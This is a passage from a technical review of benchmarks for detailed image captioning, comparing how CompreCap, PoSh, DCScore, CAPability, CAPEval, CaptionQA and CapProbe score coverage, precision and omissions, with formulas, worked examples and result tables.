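| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 70.6 | 2.50 | 2.87 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| miniGemini-HD-34B | 70.7 | 2.48 | 2.70 | 57.2 | 56.9 |
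| GPT-4V | 72.3 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 57.3 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 72.8 | 2.58 | 2.93 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| LLaVA-Next-34B | 72.9 | 2.59 | 2.79 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| People | 77.6 | 2.78 | 2.99 | 59.6 | 63.0 |

The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and people beat all of them on every measure. Ten people each described 56 images. They were told to be as comprehensive as possible, but were not told to concentrate on objects or relations. The models' prompt did include that hint, and it helped them. With only a plain request to describe the image in detail, object coverage fell from 72.9% to 69.4% for LLaVA-Next-34B and from 72.8% to 70.2% for GPT-4o. The wording of the prompt therefore affected object coverage far more than the choice between these two models.

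The human row also measures how well one person's description covers another person's list, which is rarely tested. Even people who were trying to be comprehensive scored only 2.78 out of 5 for attributes, either because they left out many details that the annotators had recorded or because the judge's scoring is strict. Either way, a score well below 5 doesn't mean that a model is poor at recognizing what is in an image.

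### When leaving an object out raises the score

CompreCap averages the attribute score only over objects that the description mentions. If $A_i$ is the judge's rating for object $i$, and the description mentions $k$ of the annotated objects, then

$$S_{\text{attribute}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\ \text{mentioned}} A_i.$$

The attribute score is an average that excludes any object the description omits, and the relation score works the same way. Omitting an object therefore lowers the object score but is not itself penalized in the attribute and relation scores, which make up 75% of the unified score. Those two scores fall if the omitted object would have been described better than average and rise if it would have been described worse.

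Omitting a badly described object can even raise the total. Suppose annotators had marked five objects in the street photograph: the cyclist, the dented car, the woman, the traffic light and the awning. A description names the first four. The judge gives the car 5, the woman 4 and the light 4, but the cyclist only 1, because the text mentions him without saying that he is lying on the road. Object coverage is 80% and the attribute average is 3.5, or 70 on the scale of 0 to 100. Now delete the cyclist. If no other noun counts as a match for him, coverage falls to 60% and the attribute average rises to 4.33, or 86.7. With the relation score unchanged, the unified score changes by

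$$0.25 \times (60 - 80) + 0.35 \times (86.7 - 70) \approx +0.8.$$

The description has lost the victim of the accident and gained almost a point.

CompreCap does have a measure that avoids this, called S-Cov, though it isn't part of the unified score. It multiplies each object's attribute rating by $M_i$, the percentage of the picture's pixels that the object occupies:

$$\text{S-Cov} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i\ \text{mentioned}} A_i M_i.$$

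S-Cov sums over the picture instead of averaging over the mentioned objects, so an omission can't raise it. If the cyclist takes up 4% of the picture, deleting him from the description in the example lowers the score by $4 \times 1/5 = 0.8$ points. He would have contributed 4 points if the description had covered his attributes fully, while a sky that fills 40% of the picture could contribute 40.

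People outscore the best model by 4.8 points in object coverage but by only 1.1 in S-Cov. This is consistent with models mainly omitting small objects, and Lu and colleagues found that most omitted objects occupy less than 5% of the image.

None of these scores includes precision, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't measure hallucinations. Other researchers nevertheless use much the same method in *EXPLORE-Bench* (2026), which asks models to predict and describe a later scene and scores their answers for objects, attributes and relations.

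### Do models fail to see small objects, or leave them out?

When a description omits a small object, the model may have failed to detect it or may have detected it and left it out. CompreCap therefore includes multiple-choice questions about objects that cover less than 5% of the image. In one set, the model must say whether an object, such as a telephone, is visible. Half of these questions are about absent objects, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. In the other set, the model must pick which of three descriptions fits the object, so a random guess is right one time in three.

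Lu and colleagues tested nine of the ten models because GPT-4V was no longer available. On the first set, seven scored between 82% and 92%, compared with 96.5% for people. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 did best on both sets, scoring 91.7% on the first and 94.3% on the second. The two weakest models scored barely above chance or below it on the first set.

Several models that cover only about 70% of objects in their descriptions can usually recognise small objects when asked about them. The figures aren't directly comparable, because each question names the object to look for and half of the objects in the first set are absent. Still, models probably leave out some objects that they can recognise. Lu and colleagues emphasise that the models rank similarly on both tasks, which suggests that perception also affects how many objects they describe.

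Perception does fail for the smallest objects. Errors on the second set concentrate on objects that cover less than 2% of the image. When Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe a television inside a train carriage, it replied that there was no television in the image.

### PoSh: a question for every element

PoSh, the metric by Ananthram and colleagues, again uses written references but keeps the links between elements. A parser builds a scene graph for each sentence, and coreference resolution, which identifies words that refer to the same thing, then joins the graphs. For example, description A of the street introduces the cyclist in the first sentence, and in the second a car stands beside "him" and a woman kneels by "him". Coreference resolution attaches both relations to the cyclist. CAPTURE parses each sentence separately, so it cannot link "him" to the cyclist.

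PoSh then uses templates to turn every element of the graph into a question about whether the other text mentions an object, describes it as having an attribute, or states a relation between two objects. The judge is Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model that anyone can download and run. It answers each question on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (explicit and unambiguous), with instructions to accept paraphrases but not to infer unstated details. PoSh averages the five possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each, so a score can fall between whole numbers.

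When a text contains several objects of one kind, a question about one of them has to specify which. PoSh tries candidate phrases such as "the car" or "the dented car", built from the object's name, attributes and relations, and keeps the simplest one that is unique and that the judge finds in the other text. It looks for whole objects first, then their parts, and then asks about the attributes and relations of the objects it has found. This should prevent it from matching a dented car to a mention of three parked cars. PoSh also doesn't force elements into pairs, so a description that mentions three figures individually can match a reference that calls them a trio.

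PoSh asks the questions in both directions. Let $\Psi(c, d)$ be the judge's score for the presence of element $c$ in text $d$, and let $G(\text{gen})$ and $G(\text{ref})$ be the scene graphs of the model's description and the reference. Then

$$\text{Mistakes} = \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in G(\text{gen})} \Psi(c, \text{ref}), \qquad \text{Omissions} = \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in G(\text{ref})} \Psi(c, \text{gen}).$$

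The published formulas write each mean over the set of objects, but the text describes scores for every element. High values are good despite the scores' names, because the first score measures precision and the second measures recall. An omitted object stays in the average, so leaving out the cyclist can't improve the omission score, though it can improve CompreCap's attribute score. PoSh can also highlight the passages of the reference that a description doesn't cover.

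Ananthram and colleagues checked both steps by hand. For ten descriptions, the extracted graphs had an average F1 of 0.89, and PoSh attached 95% of the matched attributes to the right object. But the parser found only 79% of the relations, so about a fifth never become questions. The judge was less reliable about omissions (an F1 of 0.75) than about mistakes (0.94). This second check used 620 questions from only two pairs of texts, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that PoSh is weakest on omissions.

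### How the weights change the street example

The default version of PoSh gives every scene-graph element the same weight. The ten facts about the street contain eleven objects, counting the dented car and the parked cars separately. They also contain eight attributes (dented, red, reading BAKERY, striped, three, parked, wet and overcast) and three relations (the cyclist lies on the road, the car stands beside him, and the woman kneels by him).

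Descriptions A and C state six of the objects, three of the attributes and all three relations. Description B states seven objects, seven attributes and no relations. The table applies each metric's weights to these shares and leaves out all other differences between the metrics.

| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every element equal, as in PoSh | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Objects, attributes, relations 5:5:2, as in CAPTURE | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
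| Objects, attributes, relations 25:35:40, as in CompreCap | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

B leads under the first two schemes, and A and C lead under the third. The accident in this photograph consists largely of relations between people and things, so a scheme that gives more weight to relations also gives more weight to the accident. The same scheme would give too little weight to the main point of a picture if that point were an attribute, such as a swimmer's blue lips. The weights are assigned by type of element, but important facts can belong to any type.

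### What PoSh and its data show about omissions

Ananthram and colleagues tested four models on artworks from DOCENT, whose expert references average 251 words and 161 elements, far more than the references in DOCCI or ImageInWords. Art history students marked every passage of a reference that a model's description failed to convey. GPT-4o conveyed the most reference text, at 50.1%, followed by Molmo at 46.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 46.2% and LLaVA-1.6 at 35.9%. Most of the models made few mistakes, but all omitted a lot of the reference text.

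The exact percentages depend on how omissions are counted. When a description left out a person, the students tended to mark that person's clothes, features and position as missing too, so one missing figure could count as a dozen omissions. A museum expert who repeated some of the work marked far less, counting a missing figure as one omission. PoSh is closer to the students' approach, because it treats each attribute and relation in the reference as a separate element.

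Ananthram and colleagues also used PoSh to compare a wider range of models available in 2025. Closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro led. Open models were competitive at avoiding mistakes but left out more of the details in the reference. Both results concern art, where a reference may specify each figure's gaze and posture, so the gap between open and closed models could be smaller for everyday photographs.

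PoSh can also serve as a training signal. Ananthram and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate the expert references and another to score highly on PoSh. Seven graduate students compared the two models' descriptions of forty artworks on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive values favour the PoSh-trained model. That model did better on omissions (+0.43) but worse on mistakes (−0.24). The students slightly preferred it overall (+0.14), though they agreed with each other only weakly on overall preference.

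## How do checklists of single facts measure coverage?

PoSh gets its questions from a parser, which missed about a fifth of the relations in the texts that Ananthram and colleagues checked by hand. Other benchmarks replace the graph with a list of *atomic facts*, statements small enough that a judge can call each one true or false, such as "the car is red". A person or a language model writes out the content of the reference description as such a list. A language judge then compares the list with a model's description and labels each fact as stated correctly, stated wrongly or not mentioned. The list can include facts that fit awkwardly into a graph of objects, attributes and relations, such as the camera angle or the name of a landmark.

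### Two meanings of coverage

Suppose the judge finds $N_c$ facts stated correctly, $N_w$ stated wrongly and $N_a$ absent. Then

$$\text{item recall} = \frac{N_c}{N_c+N_w+N_a}, \qquad \text{mention rate} = \frac{N_c+N_w}{N_c+N_w+N_a}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{N_c}{N_c+N_w}.$$

Item recall is the product of the other two. Benchmarks differ in which of the first two they report as coverage, and the choice matters whenever a description contains errors. Take the ten facts about the street accident and this description:

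"A cyclist lies on the road. A dented car stands beside him and a woman kneels by him. The traffic light is green and the asphalt is wet. There is a tree and four parked cars."

Five facts are correct: the cyclist, the dented car, the woman, the asphalt and the tree. Two are wrong, because the light is red and there are three parked cars. The description omits the bakery sign, the awning and the sky. Item recall is 0.5, the mention rate is 0.7, and precision is 5/7, or 0.71. This description ties with description A on item recall and with description B, which has no errors, on mention rate.

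Wrong guesses widen the gap between mention rate and item recall. If the writer added that the sign reads BANK, the awning is plain and the sky is clear, the mention rate would rise to 1 while item recall stayed at 0.5. A mention rate still shows which subjects a model attempts to describe. But a false statement that the light is green doesn't help someone who can't see the picture, so a mention rate needs to be reported with a precision score.

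### DCScore: credit for details the reference lacks

In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced the DCScore metric and DeCapBench, a benchmark that applies the metric to 400 images with human-curated descriptions from ImageInWords. They call their atomic facts "primitive information units", the smallest self-sufficient pieces of information in a description.

People split the reference into units, and GPT-4o splits the model's description into units sentence by sentence. It also gives each object an identifier, such as cat 1 and cat 2 for two cats, and labels every attribute with its object's identifier. This should keep the colours of the refrigerator and the cabinet separate, which CAPTURE fails to do. GPT-4o then matches each unit of the description to a unit of the reference, if there is one. Finally, it checks each unit of the description against both the image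 and the reference, so a true detail that the reference writer left out doesn't count as an error.

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the units in the description, $\mathcal{P}_{\text{true}}$ those that pass the check, $\mathcal{O}$ the units in the reference, and $\mathcal{Q}$ the matched units. Precision and recall are

$$s_p = \frac{|\mathcal{P}_{\text{true}}|}{|\mathcal{P}|}, \qquad s_r = \frac{|\mathcal{Q}| + |\mathcal{P}_{\text{true}} \setminus \mathcal{Q}|}{|\mathcal{O}| + |\mathcal{P}_{\text{true}} \setminus \mathcal{Q}|}.$$

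The term $|\mathcal{P}_{\text{true}} \setminus \mathcal{Q}|$ counts true units that the reference lacks. It appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so these units count as if the annotator had listed them and the description had covered them.

The second annotator's list for the street scene has ten facts, mostly about the accident. Description B matches two of them, so its ordinary recall is 0.2. It also states five true facts that are missing from the list, which raises $s_r$ to $(2+5)/(10+5) = 0.47$. Description A states nothing beyond the list and stays at 0.5. The formula reduces the effect of one annotator's preferences on B's score, as intended, but it also nearly erases the penalty for leaving out the accident. When recall is below 1, adding any true unit raises it, whatever the unit is about. A description that matches nothing in a reference of 100 units but adds 100 other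 true units has a recall of 0.5.

The published formula can also count false units toward recall, because a unit doesn't have to be true to belong to $\mathcal{Q}$. The matching prompt tells GPT-4o to expect some errors in attributes and positions when it pairs objects. If GPT-4o matches the false unit "the light is green" to "the light is red", the false unit lowers precision but still adds to recall. Recall then partly measures what a description mentions, whether or not the details are correct.

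Many descriptions also contain statements that don't report anything visible, such as "it may rain soon". Ye and colleagues have GPT-4o mark these as non-descriptive. The final DCScore is the average of two F1 scores, one over all units and one over the descriptive units alone, so inferences still count, but less than observations. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training captioning models, instead prompts its judge to accept a claim only if it is true and a person could physically point to the thing in the image. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* has its judge sort claims into supported, unsupported and unverifiable, and excludes the unverifiable ones from the precision score. A sentence about the mood of a scene could therefore raise a description's DCScore, hurt it under BalCapRL's rule and leave precision unchanged under the third method.

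Judging claims instead of matching words can change results drastically. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, Qwen3.5-4B ranked last of 14 models when precision meant word overlap with the references (0.313) and first when a language model judged its claims (0.879). One example description, of graffiti showing the Monopoly Man, scored about 0.30 on overlap and 0.85 with the judge. Unlike DCScore, which checks claims against the image, the judge still relied on written references, and it marked a wooden beam as unsupported because none of them mentioned it.

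Ye and colleagues compared DCScore with human ratings of 500 descriptions. (The paper gives the number of raters only as "X", apparently a placeholder.) The Pearson correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.42 for the next best metric and 0.35 for CAPTURE. When DCScore made no allowance for omissions in the references, the correlation fell to 0.62. Detailed references written by humans and by GPT-4o gave nearly the same correlation (0.66 and 0.65), while short captions in the style of MSCOCO gave 0.55.

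Scores on DeCapBench ran from 19.2 for Qwen-VL-Chat-7B to 55.7 for FeedQuill-7B. GPT-4o scored 53.4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 46.3. GPT-4o is also the judge at every step, which may favour its own descriptions. Ye and colleagues had trained FeedQuill-7B with two rewards based on the same kind of units as the benchmark, one for a high share of correct units and one for a large number of units.

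An ablation on the older LLaVA-1.5-7B shows why a description needs both correctness and quantity. The base model scored 24.5. Rewarding only correctness raised the score to 25.2, rewarding only quantity cut it to 10.0, and rewarding both raised it to 34.5. FeedQuill's lead over GPT-4o is less impressive than it looks, because its training rewarded nearly the same things that the metric measures.

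### CAPability: one fact per image

Liu and colleagues built the CAPability benchmark by drawing one item at random from each image. It has no full reference description and covers twelve aspects of description, or dimensions. Nine use still images, including object category, number, colour, spatial relations, scene, style and camera angle. The rest concern video, and both groups include counting objects. Models annotated most of the items first, and people then checked them, with a target accuracy above 97%.

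GPT-4 Turbo classifies the item as missing from the description, described correctly or described incorrectly. Liu and colleagues compute precision, recall and hit rate with the formulas given above for precision, item recall and mention rate. They count over all the samples for one dimension instead of the facts about one image. The main score is the F1 of precision and recall, so wrong statements don't count as covered.

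An example from the paper shows how narrow each judgment is. The photograph shows seven roasted pig's trotters, and the item is their number. Gemini 1.5 Pro's description correctly gives seven, while GPT-4o's gives six. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's description has seven chicken thighs and never mentions trotters, so it counts as a miss, and the mistake about the meat doesn't lower the model's precision on this dimension. Under the same prompt, "some" and "various" don't count as numbers.

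Liu and colleagues also turned the items into questions and asked the models directly. Their measure "know but cannot tell" is the share of correctly answered questions for which the same model's description misses the item or gets it wrong:

$$K\bar{T} = \frac{|A \setminus D|}{|A|},$$

where $A$ is the set of items that the model gets right when asked and $D$ is the set that its descriptions state correctly.

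The table gives GPT-4o's results on eight image dimensions, in percent.

| Dimension | Mention rate | Precision | Item recall | Right when asked | Known but not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 96.0 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 94.5 | 13.1 |
| Object number | 44.5 | 67.4 | 30.0 | 47.2 | 55.2 |
| Object colour | 73.5 | 88.0 | 64.7 | 72.5 | 26.6 |
| Spatial relation | 61.6 | 90.4 | 55.7 | 79.5 | 34.7 |
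| Scene | 88.2 | 95.9 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 7.8 |
| Style | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 79.3 | 3.5 |
| Camera angle | 100.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 16.1 |
| Identity of a character | 35.1 | 80.2 | 28.1 | 37.2 | 30.9 |

GPT-4o always states the camera angle but gets it wrong a third of the time, so a mention rate alone would rank camera angle among its strongest dimensions. It is seldom wrong about the spatial relations it mentions, but it leaves out nearly four in ten. Every model was prompted to cover all of these dimensions, so a vague prompt doesn't explain the omissions.

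Seven large models answered between 66.9% and 70.5% of the questions correctly on average. The share of known items that they failed to report varied much more, from 25.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 42.6% for Qwen2-VL-72B. This agrees with CompreCap's finding that models can often recognise small objects they don't describe. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses inflate the share of known items that went unreported. But questions about colour were open-ended, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B failed to report 39.6% of the colours it could name when asked. Such omissions aren't always faults, because the items are drawn at random and a good writer might well leave out the colour of an object in the background.

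Model rankings can change with the measure. InternVL2.5-8B addressed more items than the larger Qwen2-VL-72B (68.1% against 66.2%), but Qwen2-VL-72B got more of them right (48.8% against 45.5%). CAPability and DeCapBench also rank two leading models of the time differently. GPT-4o scored seven points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on DeCapBench, but Gemini had the higher average F1 on CAPability (66.8 against 63.6), helped by its counting. The benchmarks differ in their video dimensions, prompts and choice of judge, so neither ranking refutes the other.

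Over five runs of the judging on Gemini 1.5 Pro's descriptions, precision and recall varied by only about one point. Two other language-model judges ranked the models in the same order. But because the benchmark checks only one item per image, it can't show whether a particular description is complete.

### CAPEval: fifty facts per image

*CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) covers few images but lists as many facts as possible about each. Annotators wrote long reference descriptions for 300 images, including one of 545 words, and others reviewed them. Annotators then split the references into 14,965 facts, an average of 49.9 per image, in eight groups: objects, attributes, relations, properties of the whole image, written text, people, user interfaces and world knowledge. The judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, receives only the description being tested and the list of facts, and labels each fact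 "yes", "no" or "not mentioned".

The two scores are

$$C = 100 \times \frac{N_{\text{yes}} + N_{\text{no}}}{N_{\text{yes}} + N_{\text{no}} + N_{\text{nm}}}, \qquad P = 100 \times \frac{N_{\text{yes}}}{N_{\text{yes}} + N_{\text{no}}}.$$

Coverage here is the share of listed facts that a description mentions, so even wrong statements about those facts raise it. The abstract describes Precision as the correctness of all claims in a description, but the formula, like CAPability's, includes only listed facts.

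The wording of the items adds some noise. Many take the form "Is the person's coat described as being long and black?" If a description never mentions a coat, the literal answer is no, but the judge is supposed to choose "not mentioned". Each time the judge answers no instead, it counts a missing fact as a wrong one, which raises Coverage and lowers Precision. Item recall would not change, because it depends only on the facts stated correctly.

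Liu, Wang and Zhang don't report item recall, but multiplying Coverage by Precision gives a close estimate. The last two columns of the table belong to the training experiment described below.

| Model | Coverage | Precision | Estimated item recall | Understanding | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2 | 82.5 | 66.2 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 81.4 | 63.6 | – | – |
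| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 80.1 | 60.5 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 57.5 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.5 | 86.1 | 59.0 | 60.2 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.2 | 83.5 | 52.8 | 60.9 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62.0 | 85.4 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.2 | 81.1 | 48.8 | 60.8 | 72.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.6 | 77.7 | 37.8 | 58.8 | 71.8 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 48.3 | 65.2 | 31.5 | 58.5 | 70.1 |
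| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5 | 72.6 | 33.8 | 57.3 | 71.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 45.0 | 73.5 | 33.1 | 57.5 | 71.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 43.5 | 45.1 | 19.6 | 58.3 | 65.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 41.2 | 50.4 | 20.8 | 59.2 | 65.6 |

The ten open models range from 41.2 to 68.5 on Coverage. GPT-5.5 scores higher than Qwen3-VL-32B on Coverage but slightly lower on estimated recall, because more of what it says about the listed facts is wrong. InternVL3.5-1B, the smallest model in its family, has higher Coverage than the 4B and 8B versions but lower estimated recall. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly states only about two thirds of what the annotators listed.

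### Do coverage and precision predict useful training data?

Developers use image descriptions to train other models, so Liu, Wang and Zhang tested how well the two scores predict the descriptions' value as training data. Each of the ten open models described the same pool of about 1.2 million images. The researchers used each set to train two vision-language models, one built on the CLIP image encoder and the other on SigLIP, and averaged the results on 16 image-understanding benchmarks. They also fine-tuned two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 50,000 of the images and Qwen-Image on 100,000, and tested them on three benchmarks. Only the source of the descriptions changed within each of the four set-ups.

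They then fitted a linear regression for each set-up:

$$\text{score}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_C C_i + \beta_P P_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

A coefficient $\beta_C$ of 0.1 means that, at the same Precision, a Coverage score ten points higher is associated with a benchmark score one point higher.

| Trained model | Significant predictor | Coefficient | p-value | p-value of the other predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
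| Understanding, SigLIP | Coverage | +0.118 | 0.026 | 0.274 |
| Understanding, CLIP | Coverage | +0.215 | 0.047 | 0.445 |
| Generation, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Precision | +0.189 | < 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Generation, Qwen-Image | Precision | +0.235 | < 0.001 | 0.171 |

A plausible explanation for this pattern is that a model learning to answer questions about images benefits from descriptions that cover many parts of them, while a generator trained on a false description learns to draw the wrong thing. Ten data points can't establish it, though. The regression estimates three numbers from them, which leaves seven degrees of freedom, and the ten models come from only four families, so they are not ten independent cases. Coverage and Precision also have a correlation of 0.81 across the ten models, which makes their effects hard to separate.

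The result for generation is the stronger of the two. It remains significant after a correction for testing eight coefficients, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. But it depends partly on the two LLaVA-OneVision models, which have by far the lowest Precision and the lowest generation scores. Refitting the averaged generation scores without them reduces the coefficient for Precision from 0.21 to 0.12.

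The result for understanding would not hold under the same correction, and the ten models' average understanding scores are all within four points of one another. Qwen3-VL-32B leads on both Coverage and Precision, but three models with lower Coverage produced better training data for understanding. Liu, Wang and Zhang emphasize the InternVL3.5 family, in which the 1B model's descriptions gave a better average than those from the 4B or 8B model. That advantage comes entirely from the CLIP set-up (52.7 against 49.7 and 49.3). In the SigLIP set-up, the 1B model's descriptions did worse (64.2 against 65.2 for both).

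A separate regression covered the benchmarks that test the trained vision-language models for hallucination. The paper says that Precision dominates on these benchmarks, but the regression doesn't demonstrate an effect for either Precision (p = 0.124) or Coverage (p = 0.914).

The experiment measures the effect of switching from one describing model to another, so it does not isolate the causal contributions of Coverage and of Precision, although the paper also claims that it does. The models also differ in the length of their texts, their vocabulary and which details they include, and any of these could affect training. To isolate Coverage, researchers would have to delete true facts from one set of descriptions and leave everything else unchanged.

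### How the size of a fact changes the score

All these benchmarks need a rule for where one fact ends and the next begins. Suppose a list has $n_j$ facts about object $j$, and a description states a share $r_j$ of them. Item recall is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_j n_j r_j}{\sum_j n_j},$$

which is an average over objects weighted by the number of facts about each. If a list has eight facts about a shop front and one about a cyclist, a description that covers the shop front fully and omits the cyclist scores 8/9, or 0.89.

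CAPEval's published sample checklist gives more weight to a bystander than to a roller coaster. The picture shows an amusement park with a purple roller coaster, slides, palm trees and a skyline. Of the 56 items, nine concern one bystander near a pool and four concern the roller coaster. Leaving out the bystander therefore lowers Coverage by 16 points, compared with 7 for the roller coaster. The bystander's headscarf, facing direction and position by the pool each appear twice, once in a general group and once in the group about people. The rules assign each fact to a single group, but the same fact can be listed again in different words.

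The extractor in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) removes duplicate claims only if they are identical apart from capital letters and spacing, so it would have missed these. It weights facts by type, with a colour counting twice as much as the object that has it. It also treats compound attributes as one fact when they describe the same property of the same object, such as the two colours of an awning. BalCapRL instead prompts for the shortest possible claims.

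Checklist items that combine several details are harder to satisfy. If a model states each of three details correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, it states all three correctly only 51% of the time. A list that combines them into one item will therefore give a lower recall than a list that separates them, if the judge requires every part. Some of CAPEval's items combine details, such as one that names four colours of fence panel. When a description gives three of the four, the judge has to choose between yes, no and not mentioned.

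In DCScore, people split the reference into units and GPT-4o splits the description, so the units can differ in size. The matching prompt doesn't forbid pairing two units of the description with the same unit of the reference. If GPT-4o makes two units where people made one and both are matched to it, both add to $|\mathcal{Q}|$ while the reference unit counts once in $|\mathcal{O}|$, so recall rises. Finer splitting can also change precision. A description with six true units and one false one has a precision of 0.86. If GPT-4o splits each true unit in two and leaves the false one whole, precision rises to 12/13, or 0.92, although the description hasn't changed.

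Averaging the shares $r_j$ over objects instead of facts would stop an object with many facts from dominating the score. In the shop front example, the score would fall from 0.89 to 0.5. But someone would still have to decide whether the awning, the sign and the door are three objects or parts of one. Giving the cyclist and the shop front equal weight is also a judgment about what matters in the picture.

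## Can a reader answer questions about the image from the description alone?

A checklist judge looks for stated facts, while a multiple-choice test measures whether a description can substitute for the image. A language model judge reads the description without seeing the image and answers questions about the image one at a time. The options always, or nearly always, include one for when the description doesn't give the answer. The right answers are fixed in advance, so nobody has to split the description into facts and match them with those in a reference, but someone still has to choose the questions.

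### What does an unanswered question cost?

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, and Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, both use this procedure, but they treat unanswered questions differently. CapProbe gives no credit for them. CaptionQA gives partial credit:

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong,} \\ \frac{1}{K} + 0.05 & \text{if the judge says the text does not tell,} \end{cases}$$

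where $K$ is the number of ordinary options. With four options, declining to answer earns 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 that a blind guess earns on average.

Suppose we turn each of the ten facts about the street photograph into a four-option question, and the judge makes no reading mistakes. The last row of the table shows the description from the previous section that gets two facts wrong, a green traffic light and four parked cars.

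| Description | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | CapProbe's rule | CaptionQA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 65 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 3 | 70 | 79 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 65 |
| With two errors | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50 | 59 |

CapProbe's main score doesn't distinguish A from the description with errors, while CaptionQA's rule puts A ahead. But because CaptionQA gives partial credit, an empty description would score 30, so a score of 60 is less than halfway from an empty description to a perfect one. When the model Mistral Small described documents, it scored 30.8, even though the judge declined 97.6% of the questions and got 2.6% right.

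In CaptionQA, the judge cannot decline to answer yes/no questions. If a description never mentions a dog, the judge will probably answer that there is no dog, which is correct whenever the picture has none. This may help explain why descriptions score well, averaging 85.3%, on the questions meant to catch hallucinations in natural photographs.

### CaptionQA: questions drawn from intended uses

Yang and colleagues studied whether a description can replace an image in a working system, such as a shop's recommendation engine or a program that processes forms. They chose four domains: natural photographs, documents, product pages, and "embodied AI" (scenes in which a robot or a person wearing a camera might act). For each domain, GPT-5 drafted a taxonomy of useful information and human experts revised it. The four taxonomies have 25 categories and 69 subcategories in total.

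Three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and o4-mini) wrote multiple-choice questions for each image and each entry in the benchmark's taxonomy. Yang and colleagues then gave each question to Qwen2.5-72B ten times, with the options shuffled and no image or description, and discarded it if the model did noticeably better than chance. Without this filter, a description would get credit for questions the judge could answer without it. Qwen2.5-72B is also the benchmark's judge, and a different judge might still be able to answer some of the remaining questions without a description.

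After near-duplicates were removed, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the remaining questions with access to the images. If both models chose the intended answer, the question was kept unchanged. People repaired or discarded the rest. In samples of 50 questions per domain, the share of sound questions rose from 86–88% before this check to 95–100% after it. The finished benchmark has 33,027 questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image.

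Yang and colleagues had a model answer the questions from the image, then had the judge answer them from that model's description. The table shows how many percentage points lower the judge's accuracy was than the model's.

| Model | Natural | Documents | Product pages | Embodied AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
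| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 17.1 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 24.9 | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 22.4 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 27.5 | 20.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

Replacing images with descriptions lowers accuracy least for product pages and most for robotics scenes, where many questions concern the position, material or state of small objects. Some of the loss comes from the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which may misread a good description. GPT-5's accuracy of nearly 98% from the images is also partly due to how the questions were selected, since most had to be ones GPT-5 could answer.

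CaptionQA claims in its abstract that models "nearly identical" on traditional image tests differ by up to 32% in the usefulness of their descriptions. The detailed results don't support that figure. GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B differ by 32.3 points when the judge answers from their descriptions, but they also differ by about 9 points when they answer from the image. The two models that are nearly identical on images, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, differ by 1.1 points there and 17.2 points on descriptions. The image test also uses CaptionQA's own questions, not a traditional benchmark. Even so, 17 points is a large difference between models that answer the same questions about equally well from the image.

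Performance fell when Yang and colleagues told the models what the questions would cover. Compared with a plain request for a long description, listing the taxonomy in the prompt lowered scores in 23 of the 25 categories, and by 10.8 points on average over all 25. GPT-5's score on documents dropped from 90.0 to 72.4. In the example they show, GPT-5 wrote just a few words under each heading in the list. The much shorter hint in CompreCap's prompt, to concentrate on objects and relations, had helped.

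### CapProbe: questions about every region

CapProbe bases its questions on the parts of each image rather than on a particular use. Huang and colleagues selected 346 images from three public collections, covering 37 broad subjects such as sports, religion and medicine. They used segmentation software to divide the images into 1,868 regions, an average of 5.4 per image. One program outlined separate objects, and another added background areas such as sky and walls, which they think a detailed description should also cover.

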